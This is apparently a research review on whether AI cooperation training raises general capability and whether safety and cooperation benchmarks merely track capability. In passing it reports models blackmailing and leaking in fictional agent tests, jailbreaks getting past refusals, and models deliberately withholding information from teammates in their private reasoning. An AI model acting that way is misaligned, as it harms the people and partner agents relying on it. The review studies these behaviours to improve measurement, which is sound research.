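| Arguments for cooperating (Qwen3-14B) | Team cooperation rose from 24.8% to 62.2% with one trained member and 95.6% with five | GSM8K (school mathematics): one problem in 1,319; HumanEval (programming): none |
| Forward-looking reasoning (Mistral-7B) | Cooperation rose by 14.7 to 79.3 points, depending on the game | GSM8K +2.4; TriviaQA (general knowledge) −0.7; HumanEval −0.6; MBPP (programming) −0.4 |
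| Negotiating dilemmas (Qwen3-14B) | A judge model preferred its solutions to the original model's in 63% of consistent comparisons | IFEval (following instructions) +0.4; GPQA-Diamond −2.0; AIME 2024 +2.2; AIME 2025 +1.7 |

At face value, these results are encouraging. As a rough check for Mistral, even if the whole GSM8K gain is real, ordinary progress would need a break-even slope of about six points of cooperation per GSM8K point to explain the smallest improvement in cooperation. A slope that steep is unlikely, given the evidence that reasoning can reduce cooperation.

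As a control, Hsing and colleagues also trained another copy of Qwen3-14B in the same way on 10,607 examples of generic reasoning. A team of five such copies cooperated in 31% of rounds, compared with 24.8% without training and 95.6% for the team trained on cooperation. More practice at reasoning therefore does not explain the result. Of the three studies, this one comes closest to measuring what would happen by default, but the main text gives no benchmark scores for the control, so a reader cannot calculate a slope from it.

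All three teams used general benchmarks to check that training had done no damage. But assessing spillover requires knowing whether training made the model more capable, and a benchmark that can show losses may be poor at showing gains. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, for example, an untrained model less than a third the size of Qwen3-14B already solved 94.6% of GSM8K problems, which leaves little room for improvement. HumanEval left Mistral little room to decline, since the model solved only four of the 164 problems before training and three afterwards.

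### How much "no change" rules out

Qwen3-14B solved 83 of 164 HumanEval problems both before and after training, but they were not all the same problems. The trained model solved 13 that the original had missed and missed 13 that the original had solved.

These reversals allow a calculation that Hsing and colleagues do not make. If two models attempt the same n problems and a share f of the results changes, with gains and losses about equal, the standard error of the difference is roughly

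√(f / n)

Here f is 0.16 and n is 164, so the standard error is about 3 percentage points and a 95% interval runs from about −6 to +6 points. The data are compatible with both no spillover and a gain of five points. With the same rate of reversals, narrowing the interval to ±1 point would take about 6,000 problems. Pooling several benchmarks is the practical way to get that many.

The AIME results in *Learning to Negotiate* are much weaker evidence. Each year's test has 30 problems, and Anantaprayoon and colleagues ran it twice. For the untrained model on the 2024 problems, they report an average of 28.3% and a standard deviation of 7.07, which corresponds to seven correct answers in one run and ten in the other. The untrained model's score therefore differed by 10 points between the two runs, several times the change the study reports after training.

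Adding problems does not help if training gives unpredictable results. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to cooperate without letting others exploit it. They ran the training from eight random starting points, and two runs ended in greedy behaviour. A team that trained once could have reported either a large ΔS or a failure. ΔC may also vary between runs, but the paper's main text does not report it. A convincing null result needs several training runs as well as a large set of problems.

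### Choosing the scores

A plain cooperation rate is a doubtful safety metric because an agent that anyone can exploit can still get a perfect score. Piche and colleagues show this with a game in which two agents talk and then divide coins that one of them values more. Agents trained to maximise the pair's total reward averaged 49.9 each when playing one another, close to the maximum, but earned 17.5 against greedy agents, who earned 50.6. Agents trained with the paper's own method averaged only 41.6 with one another, but lost to greedy opponents by a much smaller margin, 26.2 to 30.0. A cooperation rate would rank the first group higher. Anyone measuring ΔS should report at least how well an agent does with cooperative partners and how much it loses to greedy ones.

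A safety metric may also partly measure capability. The training reward in *Learning to Negotiate* is based on an ideal called Collective Agency, and two of its four components are knowledge and power (the capacity to carry out one's intentions). A model could therefore move closer to this ideal partly by becoming more capable.

Capability tests should cover abilities that the method might plausibly train, such as planning for a method that teaches agents to look ahead. Otherwise researchers can keep ΔC near zero by choosing unrelated tests. They should also test agents as a team, because testing each agent alone would miss gains that come from working together. In *Stronger-MAS* (2025), a single agent solved 18.3% of AIME 2024 problems, while a team solved 36.6% before any training and 50.0% after being trained together. Better mathematics was one of the project's aims, so this gain is not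 an externality, but research on teamwork could produce the same kind of gain as a side effect.

### Larger scale and published methods

The three studies that measured both effects used models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. A method that leaves the reasoning of a model that size unchanged may still improve a much larger model's reasoning. *SPIRAL* found similar gains at 4 and 8 billion parameters, but that is too narrow a range for predicting the gains in much larger models. Testing several sizes can show whether ΔC grows with model size, but only up to the largest size tested.

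The number of agents can matter just as much. In a trade-war version of Hsing and colleagues' game, one trained member raised cooperation from 32% to 36% in a team of five and from 40% to 98% in a team of ten. Researchers who had tested only the team of five would have concluded that one trained member had almost no effect.

Some spillover never appears in the trained model's scores. Piche and colleagues adapted an algorithm designed for small neural networks to make their method work. They also found a more efficient way to judge which moves in a long conversation led to better results, and they released all their code. Another team could use parts of this work to train agents for purposes unrelated to cooperation. That would speed up general progress even if Piche and colleagues' own models had a ΔC of zero.

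*SPIRAL* shows how quickly others can build on a published method. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) uses *SPIRAL* as a baseline and copies its number of training steps and samples per step for a new self-play method. Yuan and colleagues also made *SPIRAL* their main point of comparison. To look for this kind of spillover, reviewers can ask which parts of a method would still be useful with a different reward, and later check who has used them. Later use does not show that the paper caused the progress, though. Yuan and colleagues developed a technique for stabilising self-play much like *SPIRAL*'s at about the same time, so the field might have had such a technique without *SPIRAL*.

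## Testing whether a safety benchmark tracks general capability

If the safety metric in a before-and-after test mostly rises with general capability, a higher score may not mean progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed checking for this by ranking many existing models on a safety benchmark and by general capability, then calculating how closely the two rankings match.

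### From a table of scores to a correlation

The method starts with a table, or matrix, B. Each of its m rows is a model and each of its b columns is a capability benchmark, so B_ij is the score of model i on benchmark j. Some benchmarks are harder than others or spread models further apart. To make them comparable, Ren and colleagues rescale every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

Z_ij = (B_ij − mean of column j) / (standard deviation of column j)

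The next step turns each row into one number. Principal component analysis looks for weights w_1 to w_b that make the models' weighted totals vary as much as possible, on the condition that the squares of the weights add up to 1. This set of weights is the first principal component, and a model's weighted total is its capabilities score:

Capabilities score_i = w_1 Z_i1 + w_2 Z_i2 + … + w_b Z_ib

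A benchmark gets more weight the more closely its ranking of models matches those of most other benchmarks. When a reader asked why the paper doesn't use a plain average, which would weight all benchmarks equally, a co-author replied that it would probably give very similar results.

Researchers then run the same models on the safety benchmark, reversing its scale if necessary so that a higher score always means safer. The capabilities correlation is Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of scores. Without ties, it equals

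ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose there are five imaginary models, ranked from 1 (least capable or least safe) to 5 (most capable or safest).

| Rank by capability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Σd² | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
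| Rank on benchmark A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 − 12/120 = 0.9 |
| Rank on benchmark B | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 26 | 1 − 156/120 = −0.3 |

Benchmark A ranks the models in almost the same order as their capability, so a developer could expect to score well on it just by building a more capable model. On benchmark B, the most capable model ranks as the second least safe.

### Results for 26 chat models

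Ren and colleagues applied the method to 27 base models and 26 chat models, all with openly available weights. The models came from eight developers and had between 0.5 billion and 180 billion parameters. The capabilities score combined twelve benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, common sense and reasoning.

The first principal component explained 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' scores and 78.3% in the base models'. The chat figure is close to what the average correlation between capability benchmarks implies. If all b benchmarks correlated with one another at the same value r, the first component would explain a share of

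(1 + (b − 1)r) / b

Ren and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.675 between benchmarks. With 12 benchmarks, that implies a single score would capture 70.2% of the variance. The 70.8% it does capture therefore means little more than that models good at one test tend to be good at the others. Nearly 30% of the variance comes from differences that a single score cannot capture.

The paper prints correlations as percentages, so its 78.7% for the benchmark MT-Bench is a correlation of 0.787. It treats anything below 0.40 as low. These are some of the results for chat models:

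| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model answers questions about long texts correctly | 0.888 |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions in multiple-choice questions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | A judge model rates its conversation highly | 0.787 |
| CrowS-Pairs | It shows less stereotyping | 0.285 |
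| MACHIAVELLI | It does less harm in text adventure games | −0.499 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It knows less that could help with biological weapons | −0.875 |

QuALITY is in the table because researchers have used it in experiments on scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people cannot fully check. Ren and colleagues also compared safety scores with the estimated computation used to train 21 of the chat models. The correlations were often similar to those with general capability, for example 0.816 for ETHICS.

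### Moral knowledge and moral behaviour

ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a moral consideration, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what it tends to do. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge are likely to measure capability and that tests of propensity may not. The Cooperative AI Foundation draws the same distinction between cooperative capabilities and cooperative propensities.

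They also warn against relying on the distinction without measuring, and their appendix contains an exception. Refusing to assist with cyberattacks is a propensity, but scores on a test of it had a correlation with capability of −0.196 for base models and 0.404 for chat models, apparently because training had changed how this propensity relates to capability.

The MACHIAVELLI result is also uncertain because the correlations have opposite signs in the preprint and the published paper. The −0.499 comes from the preprint, where the benchmark's three scores have correlations between −0.46 and −0.53. In the version Ren and colleagues published at NeurIPS, the correlations across 22 chat models run from 0.46 to 0.55. Because the sizes nearly match, one version probably has the scale reversed. The NeurIPS version concludes that power-seeking decreases as models become more capable, but the preprint's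 figures imply that it increases. Until someone settles which is right, MACHIAVELLI is poor evidence for either claim.

### How the choice of metric changes the answer

A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% confident. Ren and colleagues applied two common measures of calibration to the same chat models, using the same questions from the knowledge test MMLU. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error had a correlation of 0.201 with accuracy, while the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955.

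The difference comes from how the Brier score is built. If p(c) is the share of correct answers among those the model gives with confidence c, the Brier score is the average over all answers of

(p(c) − c)² + p(c)(1 − p(c))

The first term is the squared calibration error. The second is small whenever the model is nearly always right. A weak model that is right 60% of the time and always assigns 60% confidence to its answers is perfectly calibrated, as is a strong model that is right 90% of the time and always assigns 90%. Their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. Since lower is better, the strong model looks better calibrated only because it is more accurate.

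The better measure's correlation with accuracy was higher on two other sets of questions, at 0.386 and 0.479 compared with 0.201. The highest of these is above the paper's own limit for a low correlation.

Correlation with general capability can differ as much between parts of a single benchmark as between two metrics. BBQ, a test of social bias, asks some questions that its short passages leave open, so the unbiased answer is "unknown". Scores on these questions had a correlation of −0.373 with general capability. The correlation was 0.768 for questions whose answers are in the passage, which the benchmark's creators included as an ordinary comprehension check. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting results on the comprehension questions as evidence of safety.

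### Does intuition predict the correlation?

For most research areas, the paper gives verbal arguments for and against working on them before it gives the correlations. Adversarial robustness, for example, is resistance to inputs designed to cause mistakes. One argument is that this resistance doesn't make a model intelligent, just as resisting poison doesn't make a person intelligent. An opposing argument is that a robust model has learned to generalise better, and that generalisation is the essence of intelligence.

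Neither argument predicts the results. On older tests, which alter or select text to mislead a model, the correlations with general capability were 0.815, 0.655 and 0.458. On tests of three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), they were −0.314, −0.428 and −0.284. One of the older tests, AdvGLUE, makes misleading changes to questions from a standard language test. The original questions already had a correlation of 0.617, so the changes did nothing to separate robustness from capability.

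Ren and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure the correlation between a safety benchmark and general capability instead of arguing about it. But their evidence that intuition is unreliable is weaker than their evidence about the benchmarks. Nobody asked researchers to predict the correlations in advance, and Hendrycks wrote the arguments on both sides. For dangerous knowledge, the paper omits the arguments because a negative correlation seemed obvious, and the measured correlations were indeed negative, from −0.811 to −0.875. A fairer test would collect forecasts from specialists before anyone ran the benchmarks.

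### What Ren and colleagues recommend

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability. Ren and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a new safety benchmark to report its capabilities correlation, and ask developers not to claim safety progress based on highly correlated benchmarks. They name grant applications as one source of safetywashing, since researchers may describe capability work as safety work to attract funding.

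They also want researchers to spend more time on problems that will persist as models grow. If a benchmark measures a real safety property and correlates highly with general capability, later models will probably do better on it anyway. The conference version adds that new safety methods should try to raise the correlation, by taking a problem that greater capability doesn't solve and finding a way of training that makes more capable models do better on it. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made larger models less toxic when earlier kinds of training had struggled to. A high correlation can therefore be a sign of past success in safety research.

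Ren and colleagues point out that a safety benchmark with a low correlation with general capability may be flawed, may have too little data to detect small improvements, or may measure something else entirely. For example, a benchmark that scored models by tossing coins would have an expected correlation of zero, so anyone who rewards low correlations without checking what a benchmark measures will also reward benchmarks with random scores.

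### Why the correlation does not measure spillover

The capabilities correlation is evidence about how much general progress helps with a safety problem, which is only one of the two questions in *Pragmatic AI Safety*. A capabilities externality is the effect of safety work on general capability, and comparing finished models provides little evidence about that effect.

TruthfulQA scores have a correlation of 0.812 with general capability, but a team could raise a model's score by training it on a list of popular misconceptions, without improving its mathematics. Another team might work on sycophancy, where the correlation is negative, and invent a more efficient training algorithm that every developer then adopts. The correlations would make the first project look suspicious and the second look safe, although the second has the larger spillover. To find out what a method does, researchers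 still have to test the same model before and after applying it.

Ren and colleagues partly accept this. They say the Brier score may be a fair way to compare calibration methods on a single model, because the model's accuracy then changes little. But they doubt researchers will keep to this restriction once a benchmark becomes popular. In research on corrupted images, for example, early metrics controlled for general accuracy, but later work abandoned them.

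### Safety training as a rival explanation

More capable models often came out later, when developers knew more about safety training, so a benchmark might correlate with capability only because the strongest models also had the best safety training. Readers raised this objection soon after the preprint appeared. They added that someone could deliberately get a low correlation by choosing models with unusual safety training.

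The base models allow a partial check, because they have not had that training. Among them, the correlation is still 0.703 for ETHICS, 0.697 for TruthfulQA and 0.642 for MT-Bench. If the training explained the high correlations, they should mostly disappear among base models, so capability itself is the better explanation for these three benchmarks.

The objection is stronger for jailbreaks. With human-written jailbreaks, the correlation was −0.792 for base models and −0.314 for chat models, so it depends heavily on training. A co-author replied to the critics that the correlations are not causal and may not hold for stronger models or new safety techniques, and that the method makes most sense for models trained in similar ways. The paper also recommends recalculating the correlations as training methods change.

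### How much can 26 models establish?

The tables in *Safetywashing* give no margins of error, but a standard approximation supplies them. It converts the correlation ρ to z = artanh(ρ), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and converts the two results back. With 26 models, this gives the following 95% intervals:

| Result | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 0.822 | 0.64 to 0.92 |
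| A benchmark exactly at the limit for "low" | 0.40 | 0.015 to 0.68 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | −0.314 | −0.63 to 0.08 |

The ETHICS result is reliable. But with a sample this small, a benchmark with a correlation of 0.40 could be almost unrelated to capability or as closely related as a typical capability benchmark, so the line between low and high correlation has little statistical meaning.

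These intervals are also too narrow, because the formula assumes that the models are independent. Eight of the 26 chat models belong to one family, Alibaba's Qwen1.5, and five are versions of Meta's Llama. If each of the eight developers counted as a single observation, which is the extreme case, the interval around 0.40 would run from −0.42 to 0.86. The correct width is probably somewhere between the two.

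The conference version includes a different check, in which Ren and colleagues removed one capability benchmark at a time and recalculated the scores. Most removals had a negligible or small effect. This suggests that the scores generally don't depend much on any single benchmark, but it doesn't test whether other models would give the same correlations.

### Which capabilities count as general

The correlation also depends on which capabilities the score measures. AdvGLUE had a correlation of 0.708 when Ren and colleagues used only knowledge benchmarks for the capabilities score, and 0.370, which counts as low, when they used only mathematics benchmarks. The two versions of the paper also classify GPQA differently. The preprint lists it as a safety benchmark because of its use in oversight research, while the conference version lists it as one of 14 capability benchmarks.

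For research on cooperation, the abilities missing from the score are the bigger problem. No benchmark in either version requires a model to plan over many turns with another agent, persuade anyone or work out what someone else wants from a negotiation. A cooperation benchmark could depend heavily on those abilities and still have a low capabilities correlation. Researchers could add tests of planning and social reasoning to the score and report the correlation with and without them.

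### Properties that follow capability and still matter

Because the correlation uses only ranks, it does not show whether any model is safe enough. Suppose five models refuse 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of dangerous requests, with the more capable ones refusing more. The correlation is 1, but even the safest model complies 95% of the time. Greater capability might eventually solve the problem, but people would use many unsafe models before then.

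Ren and colleagues therefore also look at slope, meaning how much a benchmark's score changes as capability rises. In the conference version, they accept that greater capability will improve some highly correlated properties without fully solving them, and that further safety work on those properties is worthwhile. They also consider it useful to keep measuring such properties, especially dangerous abilities that grow with scale. They are advising researchers on where to put their effort, and a high correlation does not make a property unimportant.

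### Newer models

*Safetywashing* tested models from 2024 or earlier, which are now far behind the best ones. None was trained to reason at length before answering, which matters because such reasoning can make models less cooperative. Later studies have used newer models, but mostly with different safety benchmarks, so they test the paper's general pattern more than its individual figures.

*PropensityBench* (2025) measured models' tendency to behave unsafely when working as agents. The correlation between general quality and safety was only about 0.10. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models but also among the least safe. Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly rated, was much safer than most models rated above it.

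In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured capability with MMLU and GPQA and compared it with three kinds of behaviour. They later added more models for the two safety measures.

| Behaviour | Correlation with capability, first models | After adding models |
|---|---|---|
| Completing retail tasks as an agent | 0.60 (20 models) | not measured |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
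| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 (21 models) | 0.34 (41 models) |

Capability clearly correlated with task success, but not consistently with safety. Both safety correlations rose, though the margins of error are wide enough that neither may have changed. Among models from the same developer, the correlations averaged −0.14 for blackmail and leaks and 0.26 for jailbreaks. Models of similar capability from different developers differed considerably in safety, which suggests that developers' training choices matter a lot.

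The same study shows that small samples can mislead. Among the first seven models, those that did better on one agent-safety benchmark tended to do worse on another, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A team that tests a new cooperation benchmark on half a dozen models could easily report a strong relationship that does not exist.

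### Rival methods from 2026

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) test more broadly whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing rank models alike, as they should, and agree less with benchmarks of other things. The study ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for its main analysis. To allow for related models, it calculated margins of error by resampling whole model families, which *Safetywashing* did not do.

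Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to other benchmarks of the same kind. For example, BBQ's accuracy score was more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks. The general findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

Desai and colleagues also found that how a benchmark is scored can matter more than its subject. Benchmarks that use a language model to judge free-form answers tended to rank models similarly, whatever they were meant to measure. This may explain part of the gap in *Safetywashing* between older robustness tests, which have fixed correct answers, and jailbreak tests, which assess free text. A multiple-choice cooperation benchmark might likewise resemble capability benchmarks partly because of its format.

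Wang and colleagues remove the part of each safety score that capability predicts, then check whether what remains agrees with another safety measure. This test would reject a benchmark of pure noise, which would pass a test that only requires low correlation with capability. For AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks, the remaining scores had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks. The evidence is limited because both measures concern obeying harmful requests and the 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent agent can look harmless.

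A single safety score may be the wrong thing to correlate with general capability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues) analysed 192 models' answers to individual questions from eight safety benchmarks. Three separate factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. None of these is cooperation, which most safety benchmarks could not measure because it usually takes more than one exchange. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 143 of the benchmarks it reviewed, or 68%, test only isolated, single-turn interactions.

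## What the correlation test shows for cooperation benchmarks

No one appears to have published the full correlation test for a benchmark of cooperation between agents. Ren and colleagues included MACHIAVELLI in their analysis, but its text adventures have a single player. The available evidence comes from studies that tested several models on the same games, usually for other reasons.

### When helping costs nothing

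*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) reports the figure closest to a capabilities correlation. In its test, ten copies of one model each hold different pieces of information, and each needs four particular pieces to finish a task. Over 20 rounds, they can ask one another for pieces and send them. Sending carries no penalty, the sender keeps the piece, and every agent is instructed to maximise the group's revenue. A simple program that always asks, always sends and submits immediately completes about 204 tasks.

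Across eight models, the number of completed tasks had a rank correlation of 0.08 with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the program's total, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. With only eight models, the correlation's approximate 95% interval runs from −0.66 to 0.74, so a strong relationship in either direction is still possible.

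The score also mixes competence with willingness to share. Yadav and colleagues separated the two by automating one side of the exchange at a time. When software sends all the requests, a low score suggests the model withholds information. If software answers all the requests instead, a low score suggests the model fails to ask for what it needs or to submit finished work.

| Model | Normal game | Requests automated (sharing) | Replies automated (competence) |
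|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

The last two columns have a rank correlation of −0.48, which the paper does not calculate. Eight models are too few to establish a real trade-off between the two. But if competence rose with capability while sharing fell, the total could easily have no correlation with capability.

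A low score in the sharing column may not mean that a model is unwilling to share. In the normal game, for example, o3-mini answered 95% of the requests it received. Automation sends a request for every missing piece to every agent that holds it, and some models may cope badly with so many requests. But Yadav and colleagues reject technical limits as an explanation, and they found explicit decisions to withhold information in the private reasoning of models that did poorly.

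### Stronger models kept the fish alive

Capability looked more helpful in GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In one of its three scenarios, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, so the group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends. The other scenarios, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

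Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models and counted how often the resource lasted 12 months. It lasted that long in 53% of runs with GPT-4o, 47% with Claude 3 Opus and 40% with GPT-4 Turbo. With most of the other models it never lasted 12 months, and many destroyed it in the first month. Within the GPT, Claude 3 and Qwen families, the resource lasted longer on average with each larger or newer model.

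Survival time also correlated with accuracy on one separate test, in which models had to work out the sustainable catch by forming a belief about what the others would take. Accuracy explained 82% of the variation in survival time between models, but this fit depends heavily on the few that did well, because so many failed almost immediately.

Adding one sentence to the agents' memory lengthened survival by about four months on average. The sentence was a warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Piatti and colleagues intended it to prompt the moral question "What if everybody does that?", but it also gave the agents the answer to a calculation that many models were getting wrong. The size of the improvement suggests that GovSim's scores reflected arithmetic and foresight at least as much as willingness to hold back.

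### Reasoning models and free-riding

In GovSim, even a selfish agent benefits from restraint if it thinks far enough ahead. But in a public goods game played once, a selfish agent that thinks carefully will keep its points. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a version in which four players' contributions are doubled and split equally, so each point contributed returns only half a point to the player who gave it. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in 33% when it first worked through 15 steps of reasoning.

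Li and Shirado then compared four ordinary models with reasoning counterparts from the same developers, running 100 trials of each game.

| Ordinary model → reasoning counterpart | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
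| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Cooperation fell in every pair, but by very different amounts. DeepSeek's ordinary model cooperated less than Claude did with extended thinking, so reasoning can't be the only influence. Three other games tested whether models would pay to punish unfair behaviour. In these, o1 punished less than GPT-4o, while the results for DeepSeek and Claude varied by game.

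*Corrupted by Reasoning* tested four ordinary models and five reasoning configurations over 15 rounds. Seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens a round and could put any number of them into a common pool, which grew by 60% before the members shared it. They could also join a group whose members paid to reward or punish one another. The ordinary models contributed 13.7 to 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 5.4 to 12.6 for the reasoning models. o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions.

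The model o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, with 9.3 tokens at low effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. This is the opposite of the difference between ordinary and reasoning models, so it complicates the conclusion that more reasoning means less cooperation. The trend is weak, however, because the high-effort figure comes from a single run.

### The newer suites

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas and found that the gap between ordinary and reasoning models had closed. When they played each game once, the recent models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, and it too mostly free-rode in the public goods game.

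All six had instructions to maximise their own points, whereas *Corrupted by Reasoning* deliberately gave no goal. Defection in *CoopEval* is therefore partly obedience.

Tewolde and colleagues also changed the games so that cooperation could pay. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 the payoff if everyone cooperates, the average result was:

| Version of the game | Average payoff |
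|---|---|
| Played once | 0.07 |
| New partners each round, with records of their past behaviour | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| Repeated with the same partners | 0.59 |
| Players can let a mediator choose for them | 0.70 |
| Players can agree on payments that depend on their actions | 0.80 |

The models mostly gave self-interest as the reason for their choices, even when they cooperated. GPT-4o, the most cooperative model in the single-round games, earned the least when the games included repetition, mediators and contracts. The relationship between capability and success may therefore change sign depending on the rules. Future rounds also mattered in the experiments on human intelligence, but they don't explain everything, since o1 and o1-mini also free-rode in repeated games.

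A much larger study suggests that the developer matters more than capability. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did.

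Cooperation also moved in opposite directions at OpenAI and Google. Among OpenAI's Mini models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% in version 2.0 to 56.8% in version 3. A correlation across both companies could be close to zero even though cooperation changed steeply within each.

Affonso concludes that capability benchmarks cannot reveal these dispositions, but the main text reports no correlation with such benchmarks. The dataset is public, so another team could add a capabilities score for each model and run the test. They would first have to account for the models having faced different opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another as well as fixed programs, while nine frontier models played only fixed programs. The larger Claude models cooperated about 70% of the time and the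 smaller Haiku models about 40%, which Affonso considers consistent with cooperation growing with model capacity, but some of that gap may come from the difference in opponents.

### Four kinds of score

Cooperation benchmarks measure at least four different things, and the evidence differs for each. The judgements in the last column are this report's own and are not based on a full correlation test.

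| What the score records | Evidence across models | Does it look like capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of others | Models that anticipated others' catches better kept GovSim's resources alive longer, as Piatti and colleagues found | Probably |
| Payoff from negotiation | GPT-4o earned least and Gemini 3 Flash most in the contract games of Tewolde and colleagues | Probably, though the evidence covers few models |
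| Coordination when interests agree | Affonso found similar scores across 25 models; Yadav and colleagues found large differences | Partly: competence may, willingness to share apparently doesn't |
| Willingness to contribute when interests conflict | Reasoning often reduced it, but developers and game rules mattered greatly | Not consistently |

In Anthropic's experiment with trading agents, stronger models got better prices, which supports the judgement on negotiation. Affonso adds that models that cooperate more in the prisoner's dilemma do not demand less when bargaining. A benchmark that averages bargaining results with contributions to a common pool would therefore combine two largely separate traits.

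The coordination evidence is the hardest to interpret. Affonso's scores range only from 0.62 to 0.85, so there is little variation for a correlation to explain. The category also includes matching pennies, a game of pure conflict in which one player wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ. In Tewolde and colleagues' tests, both GPT-5.2 and the much older GPT-4o regularly failed to find the cooperative option in the stag hunt, where both players do best by choosing it together.

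### A score depends on the company

A model's score on a mathematics test doesn't depend on who else sits the test. Its cooperation score can depend on little else. In Affonso's data, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its co-player had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. Leaving aside the first round, a co-player that cooperates nine times in ten would give it a cooperation rate of

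0.9 × 92.8% + 0.1 × 4.5% = 84%.

With a co-player that cooperates one time in ten, the same model would score 13%. Anyone who correlates cooperation with capability has to choose the co-players first, and that choice can change how the models rank.

Self-play can also rank agents differently from play with strangers. In Li and Shirado's repeated public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points over ten rounds, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, however, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which describes a suite of multi-agent tests, warns that agents can adapt so closely to one another's behaviour that their apparent progress disappears when they play with strangers.

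Some results describe a whole population of agents rather than a single model. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a society in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn more. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B started second-best of six models and finished second-worst, although the model had not changed. In GovSim, the lake's survival depends on the whole group. When Piatti and colleagues added one greedy newcomer to a community of GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%.

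Small changes to the prompt can matter as much as the partners. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) measured cooperation at ten payoff scales and compared the curves for five models. Six of the ten pairs of curves had a negative correlation, so raising the stakes tended to push the two models in each of those pairs in opposite directions. The amount of history in the prompt can also separate models that otherwise look identical. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues had four models play a prisoner's dilemma without reasoning first. All four cooperated at least 99% of the time when they saw one previous round, but when they saw 80 rounds, GPT-OSS-20B dropped to 25% while the others stayed at 100%.

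The software around a model can also change its score. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which 25 teams built agents around the same 9-billion-parameter model, Gemma 2. The organisers chose a single model partly so that differences in model capability could not decide the result. The agents still differed, and the best ones stood out from a simple rational agent mainly through their skill at persuasion. A test of correlation across models should therefore use the same surrounding software for every model.

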